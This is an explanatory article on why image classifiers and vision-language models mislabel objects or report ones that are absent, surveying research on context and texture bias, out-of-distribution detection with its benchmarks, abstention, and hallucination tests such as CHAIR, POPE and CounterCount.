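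Li and colleagues attribute this drop purely to the mismatch with the scene, because the photographs stayed the same. But a sheep also looks more like a cow than a truck does, so a model could have mistaken the cow for a sheep even if the grass had no effect. On their larger set of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. Half the correct answers were "yes", but GPT-5 answered "yes" only 42 per cent of the time, so it missed unexpected objects more often than it reported absent ones.

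### Skin and outline

Shane's explanation for the sheep included fur-like texture as well as green surroundings. Like its surroundings, an animal's own coat can mislead a classifier if something else has a similar pattern.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64 per cent confidence. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22.1 per cent of the time.

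Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to this test. The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, so the networks were given more texture than shape. The textures also contained pieces of outline. And people answered by clicking on icons of object shapes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

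| | Texture smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The researchers conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape (the outlines of small parts). Modern training made the same network much less fragile, and CLIP came close to the human results. The test probably understates the role of texture, because the smoothing removed only about half of it by the researchers' measure.

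The disagreement matters less for false giraffes than it seems to, because a giraffe's blotches form a texture across its flank and each blotch also has a local shape. Both studies found that older networks could recognise objects without much of their overall outline, so blotchy shade could resemble a giraffe even if nothing in the picture had a giraffe's long neck and legs.

### An elephant in a living room

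An object's surroundings include the other objects in the scene. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector, trained on COCO, often missed the elephant and in one position labelled it a chair. It also relabelled a chair elsewhere in the room as a couch and no longer detected a cup and some books.

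To see how common this was, they slid a pasted object across each of 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. They compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after pasting, and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below one half. This happened at 20.6 per cent of positions, but at only 4.5 per cent of those where the pasted object covered none of the originals. Most of the larger changes therefore came from covering the original objects. Distant objects were affected too, but much less often than the living-room example suggests.

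Rosenfeld and colleagues traced one error to features from outside the animal. A detector had labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label didn't change when they blacked out everything outside the detector's box. When they also blacked out the background inside the box, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog". In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos explains that by the top of such a network "you have everything connected to everything", so a feature anywhere in the picture can interfere with any output.

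Pasting also leaves abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs, and the researchers list these among the possible causes. Copying an object to another place in its own photograph, which leaves the same kind of edges, caused similar errors, so strange combinations of objects can't be the only cause.

### A goat in a tree

These effects combine in Shane's goat example. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how a wrong label can score highest, and nobody has measured them in Azure or NeuralTalk2. Each row gives the amount one cue adds to or subtracts from each of three logits.

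| Cue | Goat | Bird | Giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horned head and hooves | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Patchy coat | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Branches and leaves | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sky behind the animal | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Without the branches and sky, the animal's own features would give "goat" a softmax probability of 0.79. But in the training photographs, animals among branches were mostly birds, sometimes giraffes feeding from a tree, and hardly ever goats. So with all four cues, "bird" gets 0.51, "giraffe" 0.38 and "goat" 0.11.

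A small change can make the classifier choose "giraffe". If the leaves cast blotchy shade that adds 0.5 to the giraffe logit, "giraffe" wins with a probability of 0.50. It wins because it matches both the animal and the tree moderately well, although other labels match each of them better. In a closer photograph, the head and hooves could be large enough to double their contribution, and "goat" would then win with a probability of 0.47, even with the blotchy shade.

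The example assumes that "goat" is an available label, which it isn't in COCO.

### When is a context cue an error?

"Bird" is usually a good guess for an animal among branches. If the animal were only a dark speck, a classifier that ignored the tree would do worse on average. The classifier mislabelled the goat in the tree because it gave the surroundings more weight than the visible horns and hooves.

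Relying on the background is a mistake when it determines the label even though the object is clear enough to identify. Researchers can test for this by showing the classifier the same animal against different backgrounds. If it labels a clearly visible goat "goat" on a hillside but "bird" in a tree, the tree caused the error. When the animal is too small or blurred to identify against any background, the classifier can only guess. Guessing from the tree is then reasonable, as long as trees where the program is used contain about the same animals as trees in the training photographs.

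The definition also covers empty scenes. In a clear photograph of a bare hillside, the lack of any sheep-like shape is strong evidence against sheep. A network trained on few images of empty fields may give this evidence too little weight and label the photograph "sheep" because of the grass.

Whether a tag is correct also depends on whether it is meant to describe the photograph or the surrounding area. One of the landscapes that Azure tagged "sheep" had no sheep in the picture, but Shane knew that there were some nearby, so the tag was correct as a guess about the area.

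### Training on varied backgrounds

One remedy is to break the link between objects and backgrounds in the training data. Xiao and colleagues did this by training a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of networks trained on other versions of the photographs.

| Training pictures | Ordinary photographs | Pasted, same category | Pasted, random category |
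|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 |
| Pasted, same category | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 |
| Pasted, random category | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| Four times as many ordinary photographs | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 |

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 18 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs by almost 13. Most of that loss seems to come from training on pasted pictures, not from giving up useful context. The network trained on matching backgrounds could still use context, and its training pictures had the same cut edges, yet it did only 2 points better on ordinary photographs than the network trained on random backgrounds.

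Collecting more ordinary photographs worked better on every test, including the one with random backgrounds. The network still relied on context, though, and its accuracy fell by 14 points when the background came from a random category.

Training on a mix of altered and ordinary pictures may avoid the loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures of all the training photographs with those of paintings, ResNet-50 chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. Training on both kinds of picture and finishing with ordinary ones brought that accuracy to 76.7 per cent. They altered textures, but the same method might work for backgrounds.

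Another option is to remove the background when the classifier is in use. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a separate program to outline every object, then classified each one with the rest of the picture hidden. Accuracy improved greatly on several tests with misleading backgrounds and reached 100 per cent on one. But choosing the right outline remains a challenge, according to Rubinstein and colleagues. One of their selection methods uses the correct answer, and they include it only to measure how well the approach could work.

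None of these methods deals directly with Shane's empty hillsides, because they are all designed for pictures that contain an object to label. Li and colleagues came closer by giving a vision-language model further training on 600 examples like those in their test, which ask about both unexpected objects that are present and plausible ones that are absent. The model's scores improved on their test and two others. A classifier with a fixed list of objects can't learn from such questions. Xiao and colleagues' network trained on random backgrounds could identify only about 15 per cent of pictures from the background alone, so it had almost stopped using context. It would still have to label an empty hillside as one of nine kinds of object.

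## Can a classifier be made to say that it does not know?

A single-label classifier always produces a label, but a developer can add a check that sometimes withholds it. The check computes a score S(x) for each image x, which should be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. If the score reaches a threshold, the program outputs the label, and otherwise it abstains. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) note in *In or Out?* that rejecting an image can mean asking a person to look at it, putting a machine into a safe state, or giving no answer. Researchers call such a check an out-of-distribution detector, and these detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

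### Scores from the classifier's output

The standard baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), is the maximum softmax probability, which is just the classifier's confidence:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

With a threshold of 0.8, the three-label classifier that gave "giraffe" a probability of 0.73 would abstain. The method needs no extra training, but it misses many unfamiliar images because a network can give a label high probability for those too, as the CIFAR-10 network did for classrooms.

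Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which the energy score keeps. In the form that Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give, it is

S(x) = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

An image with logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 gets a confidence of 0.73 and an energy score of 2.3. A second image with logits of −2.0, −3.0 and −3.5 gets a similar confidence, 0.63, but an energy score of −1.5. The second image matches none of the labels well, and only the energy score shows this clearly. But the cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so training doesn't directly control their overall level. The energy score works only if familiar images happen to produce higher logits than unfamiliar ones.

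### Scores from the features

Other methods look at the features in the last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's list of features, a, with the average list μ꜀ for the training photographs of each label c:

S(x) = max꜀ −(a − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ꜀)

Here Σ is a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by it makes a deviation count for more if the feature usually varies little. Suppose a network has only two unrelated features, blotches with a standard deviation of 2 and grass with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image that differs from the giraffe average by 2 in blotches and by 1 in grass has a squared distance of (2/2)² + (1/0.5)², or 5. If no other label's average is closer, the image's score is −5. A simpler variant, k-nearest neighbours, measures the distance to the k-th closest training image. ViM, a hybrid, starts from the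 energy score and subtracts a penalty for the part of the feature list that lies outside the directions in which training images mostly vary.

Other methods edit the features before computing an energy score. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed maximum, because unfamiliar images often make a few features abnormally large. This is compatible with the finding by Kang and colleagues that the signal from unfamiliar images usually shrinks, since a few features can grow while the total falls.

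All of these scores use the end of the network. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use earlier layers, where corrupted photographs can be easier to tell from normal ones. For each chosen layer, they train a small extra network to re-express the layer's features as a list with only a few active entries. The score is the similarity between an image's lists and the typical lists for the label the classifier chose, averaged over the layers.

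### Outlier images and "none of these"

The methods so far leave the classifier as it is. Outlier training changes it by adding pictures of other things, together with a loss that is lowest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over its K labels:

outlier loss = −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ

With three labels, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of 1.10, while probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11 give 1.45. Alternatively, a developer can add a "none of these" label and train the network to choose it for the outliers. Both methods need outliers that resemble the unfamiliar images the classifier will receive in use, and nobody can collect examples of everything outside the training categories.

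In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) use features from the backgrounds of the training photographs instead of collecting outliers. This idea is attractive for the giraffe problem because the grass and trees around a real giraffe would become examples of something that isn't a giraffe. The researchers report state-of-the-art results on several standard benchmarks.

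Programs like CLIP can get something close to a "none of these" label without retraining. The developer adds a list of negative labels, which name things outside the label set. The score is the share of the total match that goes to the real labels:

S(x) = Σ꜀ m(x, c) / [Σ꜀ m(x, c) + Σₙ m(x, n)]

where c runs over the real labels, n runs over the negative ones, and m is the exponential of the similarity between picture and text divided by 0.01. Suppose a photograph of a giraffe has a similarity of 0.24 to "zebra", the closest ImageNet label, and 0.27 to "giraffe", a negative label. Ignoring the other labels, the ratio of the two matches is e³, or about 20, so the score is only 0.05 and the program abstains. Without "giraffe" on the negative list, the zebra would have had no such competitor.

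### Measuring a detector

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, usually given as a percentage. If two familiar images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 75. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

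AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working program has to use one. Researchers therefore also set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, and report the share of unfamiliar images that pass with them. This share is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent true positives, or FPR95. "Positive" here means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector wrongly accepts.

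Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar images are, although this strongly affects what share of a detector's flags are correct. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 5 per cent of the familiar images and 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Its FPR95 is 40 per cent. It flags 495 familiar images and 60 unfamiliar ones, so only 11 per cent of its 555 flags are correct, and it misses 40 unfamiliar images. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images were unfamiliar, the detector would have the same FPR95, but 57 per cent of its 1,050 flags would be correct.

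This is the screening-test problem that Lumley described for rare diseases. Whether the 495 false alarms matter depends on what happens to them. A photo album can leave one picture in twenty untagged without much harm, but if a wildlife survey sent every flagged picture to a biologist, the biologist would spend most of their time on ordinary pictures.

### Test sets with familiar objects in them

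To measure FPR95 for an ImageNet classifier, researchers need pictures with no objects from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but for years the pictures they used often contained such objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets. After excluding unclear cases, they found an ImageNet object in 59.5 per cent of the images from Places, 57.0 per cent from Species and 20.2 per cent from ImageNet-O. Only two of the test sets had a rate below 5 per cent.

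Some whole categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an object from an ImageNet category was there by accident. The "striped" category in a set of textures often showed zebras, and a picture of a flying fox had oranges in the background.

The contamination penalised better classifiers. A vision transformer was marked wrong because it recognised the oranges and was confident enough to pass the threshold, while an older ResNet-50 was marked right for calling the picture a squirrel monkey with low confidence. On Species, more than 85 per cent of one strong detector's supposed misses contained an ImageNet object.

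Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 pictures in 64 categories, and checked every picture themselves. Many detectors did better on these pictures than the older tests had suggested, but few methods consistently beat maximum softmax across networks. The hardest categories closely resembled an ImageNet category. The best detector accepted 98 per cent of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84 per cent of doughnuts, which it took for bagels.

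They also tried artificial images that any detector should reject. With one modern network trained only on ImageNet, two of the more sophisticated methods, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM, accepted every all-black picture, which is what a camera would produce with its lens cap on. The simpler maximum softmax method accepted none.

### Near and far

Benchmarks now usually separate "near" images, such as the fur seals, from "far" ones, such as textures or handwritten digits. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports FPR95 for an ordinary ResNet-50, averaged over three far test sets, as 51 per cent with maximum softmax, 38 with energy and 26 with ReAct. Energy does much worse on near images. Karmacharya and colleagues report that it accepted 61 per cent of the images in NINCO and 77 per cent of those in SSB-Hard, another near test set.

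Methods with negative labels show the same gap. The version in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 18 per cent of texture pictures but 61 per cent of those in NINCO. Part of the gap comes from how the test images are grouped, though. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the standard split for ImageNet depends on how hard the images are to detect, not strictly on how much they resemble the training categories.

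*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built a harder near test from ImageNet's own mistakes. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set and left 2,597 without a label. Annotators found that 655 of these clearly showed something outside the label set. One showed a Denison barb, a kind of fish, originally labelled "electric ray". Because the pictures came from ImageNet itself, a detector can't succeed just by noticing that another dataset's photographs look different.

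They tested 21 detectors on EVA02, a strong classifier. The table shows the lowest FPR95 on each of three test sets, and what that rate would mean if 100 of 10,000 images were like those in the test set.

| Unfamiliar images | Lowest FPR95 | Caught, out of 100 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist (far) | 1.2% | 99 | 17% |
| NINCO (near) | 16.9% | 83 | 14% |
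| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | 65.0% | 35 | 7% |

Even a detector that catches nearly all the plants raises five false alarms for every correct one, because the threshold always rejects 5 per cent of the familiar images. The percentages are also optimistic, since each comes from the detector that did best on that test set, and a developer can't know in advance which detector that will be. But the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels, so they are probably more confusing than most near images.

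Negative labels helped on these pictures, but only if they were specific enough. Averaged over eight models of the CLIP type, FPR95 was 78 per cent without negative labels, 75 with labels from a general dictionary, and 59 with close relatives of each ImageNet category listed by a language model. It fell to 14 per cent when the negative labels were the correct names of all the unfamiliar objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' features are good enough and that the missing words are what limits performance. That is encouraging if someone can guess which unfamiliar objects will appear, but having to guess them is a form of the original problem.

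Detectors also don't transfer reliably between networks. In tests by Guglielmo and Masana, ASH, a method that drops most features and enlarges the rest, had an AUROC of 90 with a ResNet-50 but 23 with a vision transformer. The lower score means it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than images from the training categories. ASH sets its scaling factor by dividing the sum of all the features by the sum of the largest ones, which makes sense only if no feature is negative, but many newer networks allow negative features.

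### Confident mistakes about known categories

A classifier can also mislabel an image from a category it was trained on, such as a goat in a tree that it labels as a bird. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) study confident errors of this kind, because a program that automatically accepts confident answers will pass them on without warning. Their detector has to rank right answers above wrong ones, whether or not the image is familiar.

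They argue that maximum softmax has a blind spot. It reduces a network's features, 768 of them in one vision transformer, to a single number, and small changes in almost every direction leave that number the same. Their method, CANARY, first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, since the classifier's confidence already reflects most of what these say about the label. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted label. It then converts both this distance and the confidence into percentiles among correctly classified images, and combines them:

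S = w ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) ln(typicality percentile)

Tuning on ordinary images still gave confidence most of the weight, with w between 0.70 and 0.95. Shin and Kim tested five networks on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and naturally difficult pictures. By their main measure, CANARY matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons.

But the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 85.37 to 85.45 for the vision transformer and from 83.18 to 84.06 for EfficientNet-B4, the network whose confidence was least informative. Detectors designed for unfamiliar images often did worse than confidence alone. For the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 42. A developer who chose a method based on unfamiliar-image benchmarks could therefore make confident mistakes harder to catch.

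Shin and Kim say that CANARY can't catch an error when the image is "genuinely typical of an incorrect class". The partial match discussed earlier would be an example. If blotchy shade produces the same features as a giraffe's coat, the distance to the training giraffes is small and the confidence is high, so neither part of the score reveals the error.

### Making abstention the default

Kang and colleagues made abstention one of the classifier's choices, instead of applying a threshold after it has chosen, and designed the training so that abstaining would be the default guess. Their network predicts the reward for each action, and the program takes the action with the highest predicted reward. A correct label earns +1, a wrong label −4, and abstaining 0.

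If a label has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Below that, abstaining pays better. For CIFAR-10, where each of the ten labels is right for a tenth of the images, a network that ignored the image would predict 5 × 0.1 − 4, or −3.5, for every label and 0 for abstaining. So a network that drifts towards its default as images become stranger should abstain more and more often.

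On four image datasets, the reward network abstained more as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. Both earned about the same reward on familiar images, but the reward network did increasingly better on unfamiliar ones. Its rewards were much closer than the ordinary classifier's to those of an ideal version, which abstained whenever its confidence fell below the best possible threshold and had been adjusted using the unfamiliar test images.

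The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it had no rule for abstaining. A fairer baseline would have abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.8, without any adjustment on the test images. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is probably not the best available. They wanted to show that the choice of loss determines what a network predicts by default when an image is unfamiliar, and the experiments support that.

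The design works only if no label is too common in one type of scene. In the earlier example with giraffes in 90 per cent of one type of scene, a network that recognised only the type of scene would predict a reward of 5 × 0.9 − 4, or +0.5, for "giraffe", and would give that label. For the blotchy patch, with a probability of 0.75, it would predict −0.25 and abstain. A developer could prevent the first error by raising the penalty for a wrong label above 9, since with a penalty of c the program gives a label only when its probability exceeds c/(1 + c). But the program would then also abstain on many pictures that it could have labelled correctly.

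### When the unfamiliar image looks familiar

A photograph of an empty savannah has the same sky, grass and trees as many training photographs of giraffes. The classifier may therefore compute similar features for it and equally large logits. If it gives "giraffe" a probability of 0.9, the picture passes a confidence threshold of 0.8 and is wrongly labelled a giraffe.

*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) distinguishes detectors that model the training images from detectors that use the classifier's output. The first kind can detect that an image is unusual but not whether this matters for the label. Both kinds could miss an empty savannah, because the picture looks ordinary and the classifier's output for it is ordinary too.

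There is some direct evidence of this. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. When 70 per cent of the birds had the matching background, detectors accepted as familiar an average of 37 per cent of ordinary unfamiliar images but 74 per cent of pictures showing only land or water. If the 100 unfamiliar images in the base-rate example were all empty scenes like these, 74 would pass.

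The link between bird and background explains only part of this. When each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, so that the background did not help predict the label, detectors still accepted 60 per cent of the empty scenes. With 90 per cent matching, they accepted 74 per cent, almost the same as with 70 per cent matching. Some of the difficulty probably arises because every training picture included land or water, which made those surroundings familiar whatever the bird.

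Most benchmarks would not reveal the problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues excluded pictures without an object, and Bitterwolf and colleagues removed those in which the named thing wasn't visible, such as photographs of animal tracks. Both groups needed to be sure what each picture showed. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which extends the problem to objects that often appear together, says that suitable datasets are scarce.

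A detector can also do well on a benchmark by responding to the background instead of the object. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), a paper on programs that draw boxes around objects, proposes a check for this. It computes the detector's score for boxes that contain no object, in both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. If the score describes objects, it doesn't separate the two groups, and the AUROC is 50. Any other value means that the score separates the pictures by their backgrounds. A detector that fails this check might correctly reject a giraffe in a shopping centre because of the shopping centre, and accept a giraffe label on an empty savannah because the savannah is familiar.

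## Do current models understand a scene as people do?

A vision-language model isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, as a classifier is. It can describe an empty savannah as empty and answer "no" when asked whether there is a giraffe in it. If such a model still reports animals that aren't there, the lack of a "none of these" label can't be the reason.

### Counting invented objects

The standard measure of false reports in captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It looks for COCO's 80 categories in each caption, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks them against the photograph's labels and the captions that people wrote for it. CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

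CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Suppose a program captions one photograph "a cat on a bed" and another "a dog on a chair with a frisbee", and everything it mentions is in the photographs except the frisbee. One of the five objects mentioned is missing, so CHAIRᵢ is 20 per cent. One of the two captions mentions a missing object, so CHAIRₛ is 50 per cent.

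The image captioners of 2018 mentioned an absent object in 7.4 to 17.7 per cent of their captions. The rate usually rose when the test photographs showed pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions, in one case from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent. The one captioner whose rate did not rise had an unfair advantage, because its object detector had been trained on some of the test photographs.

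Rohrbach and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors by training two simpler programs. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the previous words alone. In one example, a captioner's output included broccoli "and a fork" for a plate that had no fork. The image program predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot or a dining table, while the language program's top prediction for the last word was "fork". The error therefore probably came from common wording in English captions.

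Captioners can also learn to report an object because it often appears in photographs with another. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) show two captioners adding a surfboard and a frisbee to a beach that had neither. To weaken such links, the researchers swapped objects in the training captions, so that "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog". They also gave the captioners a list of objects found by a detector. For one captioner, the list alone reduced CHAIRₛ from 10.1 to 6.4 per cent, and swapping objects lowered it only a little further, to 5.9 at best. Uneven pairings in the training data explain some of the false reports, but better information about the image reduced them much more than swapping objects did.

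*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied CHAIR to five early vision-language models. One of them, LLaVA, mentioned an absent object in 33 per cent of its captions when asked for a "short caption" and in 63 per cent when asked for a "brief description". The two requests mean nearly the same thing, but the second produced longer answers, which had more room for mistakes.

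To avoid this problem, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is present. The other half name absent objects, chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. Asking whether there is a giraffe in a photograph of an empty savannah would be an example of the last kind.

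Some early models barely distinguished present objects from absent ones. Even when asked about randomly chosen objects, LLaVA answered "yes" 95 per cent of the time and was right only 54 per cent. Programs trained on VQA also tended to answer "yes".

The POPE paper also examined which absent objects the models mentioned in captions. On average, 42 to 55 per cent of them belonged to the ten most frequent categories in COCO, which make up only an eighth of its categories. In photographs with a dining table, 56 to 66 per cent belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with one. Frequent objects also fit many kinds of scene, so the correlation doesn't prove that frequency itself causes the errors.

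These figures explain false chairs better than false giraffes. The 30 most frequent categories accounted for 67 to 75 per cent of the absent objects. Giraffe ranks 49th, among the 50 categories that made up the rest. Co-occurrence could still produce a false giraffe in a suitable scene, but the published analysis covers dining tables, chairs and cars.

Newer models do better, but they still report objects that aren't in the image. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a POPE score of 87.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 82.8 for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. In longer captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned an absent object 35 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When the researchers selected photographs with a dining table but no person, cup or bottle, a model often reported those missing objects anyway.

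### Covering objects in familiar photographs

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used POPEv2 to test whether a model makes fewer mistakes about photographs from its own training data. They took 500 photographs from COCO's training split and covered one object in each with a black rectangle. They then asked the model whether the object was in the image, once for the original and once for the covered version.

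LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly for 95 per cent of the originals but only 49 per cent of the covered versions. Nine of the eleven models scored below 70 per cent on the covered versions, and larger models weren't reliably better. The smallest Qwen2-VL model scored 94 per cent, and the largest scored 64.

The researchers built a similar test from photographs outside the training split, and LLaVA-1.5 made fewer mistakes on those than on photographs it had trained on, perhaps because it had learned which objects belonged in the training photographs. This is suggestive, but they compared the two sets for only one model, and the sets may have differed in difficulty.

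A covered object is also different from an absent one. If a photograph shows someone holding a lead that disappears behind a black rectangle, a viewer might reasonably say that the photograph contains a dog. The researchers had people check that each object was no longer visible, but don't report how people would have answered the questions. Some of the models' errors may be sensible guesses about what the rectangle hides.

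### A giraffe without spots

In a 2023 AI Weirdness post about the spotless calf, Shane described a "very brief and entirely unscientific" test of two models with online demonstrations, MMICL and InstructBLIP. Neither reliably noticed that the giraffe in the photograph had no spots. InstructBLIP also described two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella, none of which were there.

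When Shane asked InstructBLIP whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", it answered "striped". When she put "spotted" first, it answered "spotted". It gave the same answers for a giraffe with normal spots, so the answers evidently depended on word order and didn't show that the model expected spots. Without this check, "spotted" would have looked like a clear case of expectation overriding the picture.

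### Counting legs, ears and heads

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, studied such expectations systematically. They used an image generator to make pictures of familiar things, then to change the number of one part in each picture and leave the rest alone. The altered pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. People checked every picture, and the researchers regenerated those that failed. The final set has 554 pairs of original and altered pictures, covering 379 subjects in 17 categories.

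In the main test, a model chooses from four answers to how many of a given part the subject has, including the correct number and the usual one. These two numbers are the same in normal pictures, so the model can answer correctly without counting, but it has to count in edited pictures.

Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the edited ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. The models gave the usual number for 39.1 per cent of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4 per cent, so 77 per cent of their errors matched the usual number. If the models had only been bad at counting, their errors should have been more evenly spread. Their average accuracy on the edited pictures was still only 46.8 per cent when they had to supply the number themselves, so the answer options don't explain the result.

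Removing a part misled the models more than adding one. When an animal had lost a leg, for instance, they gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when the picture had extra parts. Accuracy on edited pictures also varied by subject, from 20 per cent for insects and other crawling creatures to 82 per cent for buildings.

The human scores are based on the majority answer of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds, whereas each model answered alone. If each person had an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority would still be right about 98 per cent of the time. The scores show that the edited pictures are clear enough for a group to agree on the answer, but a typical person may have made more mistakes than 97.5 per cent suggests.

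### What helped the models count

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the picture. They blurred everything except the parts to be counted, to make the subject harder to recognise. They also warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to "Count only what you actually see". For four models, they turned on reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

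The remaining method changed the models' attention. When a vision-language model produces a word, it combines information from many patches of the image and from the earlier text. Attention weights, which a softmax calculates from raw scores, determine how much each contributes. In a selected group of the model's attention calculations, the researchers added ln α to the raw scores of the patches that show the counted parts. This multiplies those patches' share by α before the shares are rescaled to sum to one. If the patches had 5 per cent of the attention and α is 3, their new share is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14 per cent.

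The table shows the average effects on edited pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Answers with the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the rest of the picture | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning about altered images | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

All four helped, but none came close to removing the 42-point gap between normal and edited pictures. The attention result is a best case, since the researchers tried twelve settings for each model and reported the best one. People gained almost nothing from the warning, because their majority answer was already right for nearly every picture.

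The blurring results suggest that recognising the subject triggers the usual answer. Naming the subject in the question seems to matter less, since accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal".

### Stronger models and harder questions

CounterCount includes two closed models, whose makers don't release their weights: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on edited ones. Two open models did better on the edited pictures: Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1 per cent.

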